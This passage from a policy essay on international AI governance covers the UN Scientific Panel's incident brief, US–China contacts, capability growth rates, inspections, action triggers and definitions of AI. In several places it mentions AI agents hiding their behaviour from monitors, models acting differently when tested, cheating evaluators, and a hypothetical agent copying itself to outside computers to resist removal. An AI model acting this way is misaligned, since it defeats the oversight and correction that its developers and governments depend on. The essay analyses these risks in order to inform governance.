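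The evidence from China is more suggestive. On the day the Panel published its brief, Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported the brief's findings without disputing them, including the warning about agents that hide their behaviour. This is weak evidence of belief, because the headline identified the agents as American and a state news agency has good reason to publicise a rival's embarrassment. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival.

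China's leadership uses *Qiushi* to tell party officials what it wants them to think, so the essay is harder to dismiss as propaganda for foreigners. But China trails in the AI race and wants a larger say in the rules, so it also gains if everyone takes the danger seriously. Chinese officials would give stronger evidence of their beliefs if they disclosed a serious incident at a Chinese company or accepted a limit that put China at a disadvantage. The United States could give similar evidence by reporting an American failure to Beijing before journalists found out about it.

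Even where beliefs did change, it is hard to attribute the change to the incidents. The sentences announcing the US–China channel do not mention a particular event, and the governments were also under pressure from Coxon's resignation and the companies' own appeals. The clearest case is the Panel's brief, which was about the incident and drew general lessons from it. But the Panel's members were already experts on AI, and some had expected something like this for years, so the incident confirmed their views more than it changed them.

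### Promises without obligations

None of these steps requires companies to report incidents or governments to pass on warnings. The Panel's brief contains no requirements, and the Council's meeting was a briefing. The two governments announced their channel in statements rather than a treaty, and Bessent's description is the main source for what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. The General Assembly committee's draft would not be binding even if the full Assembly adopted it.

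Within five months of Chernobyl, governments had a treaty ready on reporting nuclear accidents, using a definition that experts had already written. The AI incidents of 2026 frightened the public much less, and there was no agreed definition of an AI incident. The 2026 incidents look more like Three Mile Island, which led only to voluntary guidelines. Those guidelines later supplied the wording for a binding rule, so a definition of an AI incident could be worth having even if it is voluntary at first.

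It is too early to say whether any of this will last. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Miliband has promised to make control of AI central to the group's discussions and to seek a single set of global safety standards, but the United States has already asked the group not to govern AI.

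## Whether international bodies can learn as fast as AI changes

The UN Panel explained the Hugging Face intrusion two months after OpenAI disclosed it. That is quick for an international body, but AI systems improved in the meantime. If AI changes faster than an institution can report on it, the institution's lessons can be correct but out of date.

### The bodies that are meant to keep up

The UN General Assembly set the UN Panel's mandate on 26 August 2025 in its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They write one summary report a year, plus topical briefs when they see a need. They may not tell governments what to do. They also may not study military AI, so they can examine how AI might help a terrorist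 make a pathogen but not how it might help an army make one.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, after three months' work, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Much of the report concerns how hard AI has become to measure. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026, and many older tests can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. The Panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. The Panel's latest brief, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarised in November, is about what countries need to benefit from AI.

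Each year the Panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries took part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6–7 July. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, found little common ground in the official statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted to ground AI in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Many delegations wanted some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should stop AI from endangering peace or security. They agreed most about wider access to the technology.

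Consultations before the meeting had shown a similar split. According to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*, capacity-building was governments' top priority, while most other groups put safety first. In an 18-page summary published on 8 September, the two diplomats who chaired the Dialogue found some convergence, for instance on AI's promise for development, but acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Their successors, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job, according to Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

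The International AI Safety Report is older than both UN bodies. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which came out in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Like the UN Panel, the writers make no specific policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, which often cites the report, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

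Neither group tests AI models itself. National AI safety institutes do that work, and ten of them (counting the EU's AI Office) formed an international network in November 2024. China is not a member. In July 2025 the network published a joint test of AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The institutes ran it mainly to learn how to test consistently across countries. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. The UN Panel lists it among several useful venues that are all "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and calls the institutions needed for independent assessment embryonic.

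### Two versions of the evidence dilemma

The Panel's version of the evidence dilemma stresses the danger of waiting too long. The Panel took the idea from the Safety Report. The report's first edition, in January 2025, gave more weight to the risk of acting early, since measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but it also warned that AI might improve too suddenly for a late response to work.

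Evidence can be missing because researchers have not yet gathered it, or because it cannot exist yet. Faster reporting helps with the first problem. If a company knows that its agents evade their monitors, a minister could be told next week. But nobody can observe how a system far more capable than today's will behave, however frequent the reports. The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to better tests, ways to examine a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. These would mostly reduce the delay in getting evidence about systems that can already be studied. For systems that do not exist yet, governments will still have to rely on theory and extrapolation from weaker ones.

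### How much AI changes while institutions work

The Panel's most useful figure for comparing the two speeds comes from a study by METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. METR gives AI agents software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then estimates the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete on half its attempts. The Panel reports that this length has been doubling every four to seven months, and that the faster rate is more recent.

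If the length doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/*d*. The table applies this to the delays in some of the earlier cases and to the UN-backed body that assesses biodiversity, which takes about three years to produce each report.

| Delay | Growth if the length doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
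| Chernobyl to the first two conventions, five months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| End of the Cuban missile crisis to the partial test ban, just over nine months | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| One yearly report to the next, 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| One biodiversity assessment to the next, three years | 35 times | 512 times |

The first two rows make institutions look faster than they were. Diplomats wrote the Chernobyl conventions in a summer partly because experts had started work on the definitions in May 1984, 28 months before the signing. Over 28 months, the length of task AI can complete would grow by a factor of 16 to 128. The test ban also followed years of negotiation. A body that started preparing only after an AI disaster would need longer than the five months between the Chernobyl accident and the signing.

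Annual reports also go out of date before they are replaced. The Panel's charts of test scores stop in spring 2026, and its next annual report is due in May 2027, so a minister who consults the first report just before the second appears will be using data about a year old. Forecasts can go out of date too. In February, the Safety Report cited a doubling time of seven months for the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which meant they could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Leading models have already passed that mark.

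These multiples measure capability, not danger. A model that can do eight hours of programming is not twice as dangerous as one that can do four. According to Bengio, loss of control also requires a misaligned goal and an environment that lets the agent pursue it, and developers could reduce both while capability grows. The skills that help attackers also help defenders. With the help of AI, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with a clear right answer, so they are weak evidence of whether a model could manipulate an official or grow a virus.

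Risk could also rise faster than the trend suggests. Suppose that copying an AI system onto outside computers and hiding it there would take a skilled person 20 hours. An agent that can manage only 10-hour tasks will usually fail. If the length of task it can manage doubled once more, it could do the job, and the risk could jump within a few months after barely changing for years.

Institutions do not have to keep pace with AI in everything. The duty to warn other countries about a radioactive cloud still applies even though reactors have changed, and a duty to report AI incidents could be just as durable. But a rule that depends on a particular test score could be obsolete within a year. Slow learning does the most harm where a rule, or a decision to act, depends on what the newest systems can do.

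### Faster reports and better data

Briefs between annual reports are the easiest remedy, and the September brief on the intrusion is a precedent. It took two months, during which the length of task that AI could handle would have grown by 20 to 40 per cent. If the Panel had saved its findings for the next annual report, governments would have waited until May. The Safety Report had already published two "key updates" in the autumn of 2025 because its writers thought a yearly report was too slow.

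Publishing faster leaves less time for checking. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the Panel's briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Even slow review misses some errors. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which spends six or seven years on each assessment, wrote in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 and did not withdraw the claim until 2010. Reviewers of a brief written in weeks have even fewer chances to catch a mistake, and a serious mistake about a named company would give hostile governments a reason to ignore what the UN Panel published next.

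The Panel could write the September brief quickly because OpenAI and Hugging Face had both published accounts of what happened. It usually has less information. The Panel says that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Some ways to check whether a model is being honest require access to its internal calculations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

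The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that an international body can inspect private companies. Since 1997 its inspectors have visited civilian chemical plants, about 240 in a normal year, to check that nobody is making weapons. Companies can protect trade secrets, for example by covering unrelated equipment. The system takes money and staff time, and inspectors see only a small fraction of the plants each year. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of any site they suspect, but none has ever done so, perhaps because accusing another government can have serious consequences.

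Inspections would put more at risk for AI companies than for chemical companies. An inspector might learn the layout of a chemical plant, but someone who copies a model's weights has the product itself. Inspectors could avoid much of this risk by running their tests on the company's own computers and taking away only the results. Even then, a model might detect the test and behave differently. Records of what AI agents did in ordinary use would be harder to fake, but they contain customers' private information.

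### Agreeing beforehand when to act

Even a government with good data may spend months arguing about whether the data justify action. It could have that argument in advance by agreeing on a level of evidence that would trigger a particular response.

Aid agencies already do this with drought. They once waited for crops to fail before appealing for money, but some now release cash automatically when forecasts of rainfall or harvests cross an agreed threshold. The Panel cites evidence from 12 countries suggesting that families who get help early are less likely to skip meals or sell their possessions to get by.

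Forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when to act. If acting early costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, if sending cash before a drought costs $2 million and would prevent $10 million in losses, it is worthwhile once the chance of drought passes 20 per cent, although about four in five alarms at that level will be false. An aid agency that will not tolerate false alarms has to wait until the crops are visibly dying. This is the evidence dilemma on a small scale, and the agencies deal with it by deciding before a crisis how often they are willing to be wrong.

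A badly chosen trigger can be worse than none. In 2017 the World Bank set up an insurance scheme to pay poor countries quickly during epidemics. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the insurance paid nothing because the rules also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. It did pay for COVID-19, but only after the outbreak had lasted twelve weeks, when the virus was already almost everywhere. Investors had wanted precise conditions so that nobody could dispute a payout, but those conditions fitted the real epidemics badly.

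An AI trigger might require governments to meet within a week if two safety institutes independently found that a model could copy itself onto outside computers and resist removal. The developer would have to cut the model off from the internet until that meeting. Leading companies already have thresholds, but the Panel points out that the companies set these themselves, with no standard test and no outside verification.

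It is easier to agree on a trigger for drought payments than on one for AI, because the people who receive the cash have no reason to dispute the rainfall figures. A company that stood to lose its best product would dispute the test results, and it might avoid running any test that could set off the trigger. Governments could partly prevent this by requiring the test before release and treating a missing result as a failure. Agreeing in advance usually also helps because nobody knows who will lose. With AI, everybody knows the loser would probably be an American company, so the American government has less reason to agree than other governments.

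### Rules that can change

A trigger agreed in 2027 may measure the wrong thing by 2029, so governments would need a way to revise it. The simplest is a review clause, which commits them to revisit the rules by a set date.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone has one of the most successful systems of scheduled treaty reviews. Its members must review its limits at least every four years, using new scientific, technical and economic assessments, and they have repeatedly tightened the limits. Other reviews achieve much less. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to review it, and the conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed document. The ozone reviews start from an assessment that members broadly accept, and members' interests have mostly aligned since industry found substitutes. Scheduling reviews in a treaty could not have created either of these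 conditions.

A review also gives opponents a chance to undo what exists. The UN Panel and the Dialogue will face that risk in September 2027, when governments review the Global Digital Compact. Under the General Assembly's resolution, governments may then decide whether the two bodies' terms of reference should continue. The Panel will be about two years old and could emerge with a stronger or weaker mandate.

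After a review, governments still have to change the rule, and an ordinary amendment can take years to ratify. The drafters of the nuclear safety convention left out detailed standards because they feared that delay. The Montreal Protocol has a quicker method for gases it already covers. Members can tighten a limit by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries, and the new limit binds all members six months after formal notice, without ratification. In practice, they have always agreed without voting. Adding a new gas still requires an amendment, so members had to adopt the Kigali Amendment to limit hydrofluorocarbons.

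Another method, used in shipping, is to let amendments take effect unless enough members object. A 1960 treaty on safety at sea required two-thirds of its members to approve an amendment, and none of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Under the treaty that replaced it in 1974, an amendment to the technical rules takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members that together represent at least half the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this method to bring in a security code for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which took effect in July 2004. That was fast for shipping, but on the Panel's figures the tasks AI can do would become 6 to 25 times longer in the same period.

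The European Union can move faster within its own borders. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can change this threshold without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The threshold will need to change because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

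All these methods require governments to accept future rules they have not seen. European governments tolerate this because they have shared a legal system for decades. The ozone treaty allows it only for gases that its members already agree are dangerous. A first AI treaty could similarly set duties such as testing and reporting in its main text and leave the test methods and thresholds to an annex that members could update quickly. The United States objected even to a non-binding resolution in November, so it is unlikely to give other countries that power over its companies soon.

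### Whether governments should approve the science

The Panel saved time by leaving governments out. At the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts, and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The process takes years, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. But a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. No government approved the Panel's July report, and its opening pages state that it does not represent the views of the United Nations.

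Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the Panel when they designed it. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in the Council's article that those countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel and a bigger role in nominating its experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that left open how the Panel would set its working rules. The resolution passed by consensus, but the United States voted no when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026.

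If Haas and Haas are right that experts' ideas take hold only when powerful members adopt them, the Panel could be ignored even if it is independent and fast. But line-by-line approval would give the American and Chinese governments a chance to delay or weaken a warning about their own companies. The Panel could use different procedures for different jobs. It could keep publishing briefs on incidents without government approval, since speed matters most there, and let governments comment at length on the slower findings that might support a treaty. Governments could also choose more of the questions without having a say in the answers. But they have so far been more interested in capacity-building than in safety, so they might choose fewer questions about safety.

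Almost everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of technology companies, yet four of its members have their main jobs at large American ones. Oweke doubts that the Panel can keep out company influence. But excluding these members would have deprived it of some of the people who know most about frontier AI. Experts who work for companies do not necessarily side with them, since atmospheric scientists in the chemical industry stood by findings that hurt their employers. The resolution requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest, which helps readers know when to be suspicious but does not remove the conflicts.

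### The people missing from the definition

Some critics think the July report is already too favourable to companies. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the report's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In 2023 it replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". The report's definition leaves out objectives and describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act".

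Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI seem to come from nowhere, and that laws which copy it will also fail to account for where AI comes from. Like Tucker and colleagues, Salvaggio thinks that talk of machines with minds of their own suits the industry, whether it comes from enthusiasts or people who fear extinction.

The Panel did address the role of developers. Salvaggio acknowledges that the report blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". The report also stresses that private firms make many choices about training, safeguards and release on their own. Besides, a definition need not assign blame. Traffic law can define a car without mentioning the manufacturer and still hold the manufacturer liable for faulty brakes.

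But laws and treaties can reuse a report's definitions. The EU's AI Act took most of its definition of an AI system from the OECD, and a treaty on AI incidents might borrow from the Panel. Somebody has to have the duty to report incidents, and companies can more easily argue over who that is if the text describes only what machines do.

Returning to the 2019 wording would create a different problem. An agent that learned in training to cheat its evaluators was pursuing an objective that no person had defined, so a strict reading of "human-defined objectives" might exclude the systems that worry the Panel. A better definition would mention both the objectives developers set and those a system picks up in training.
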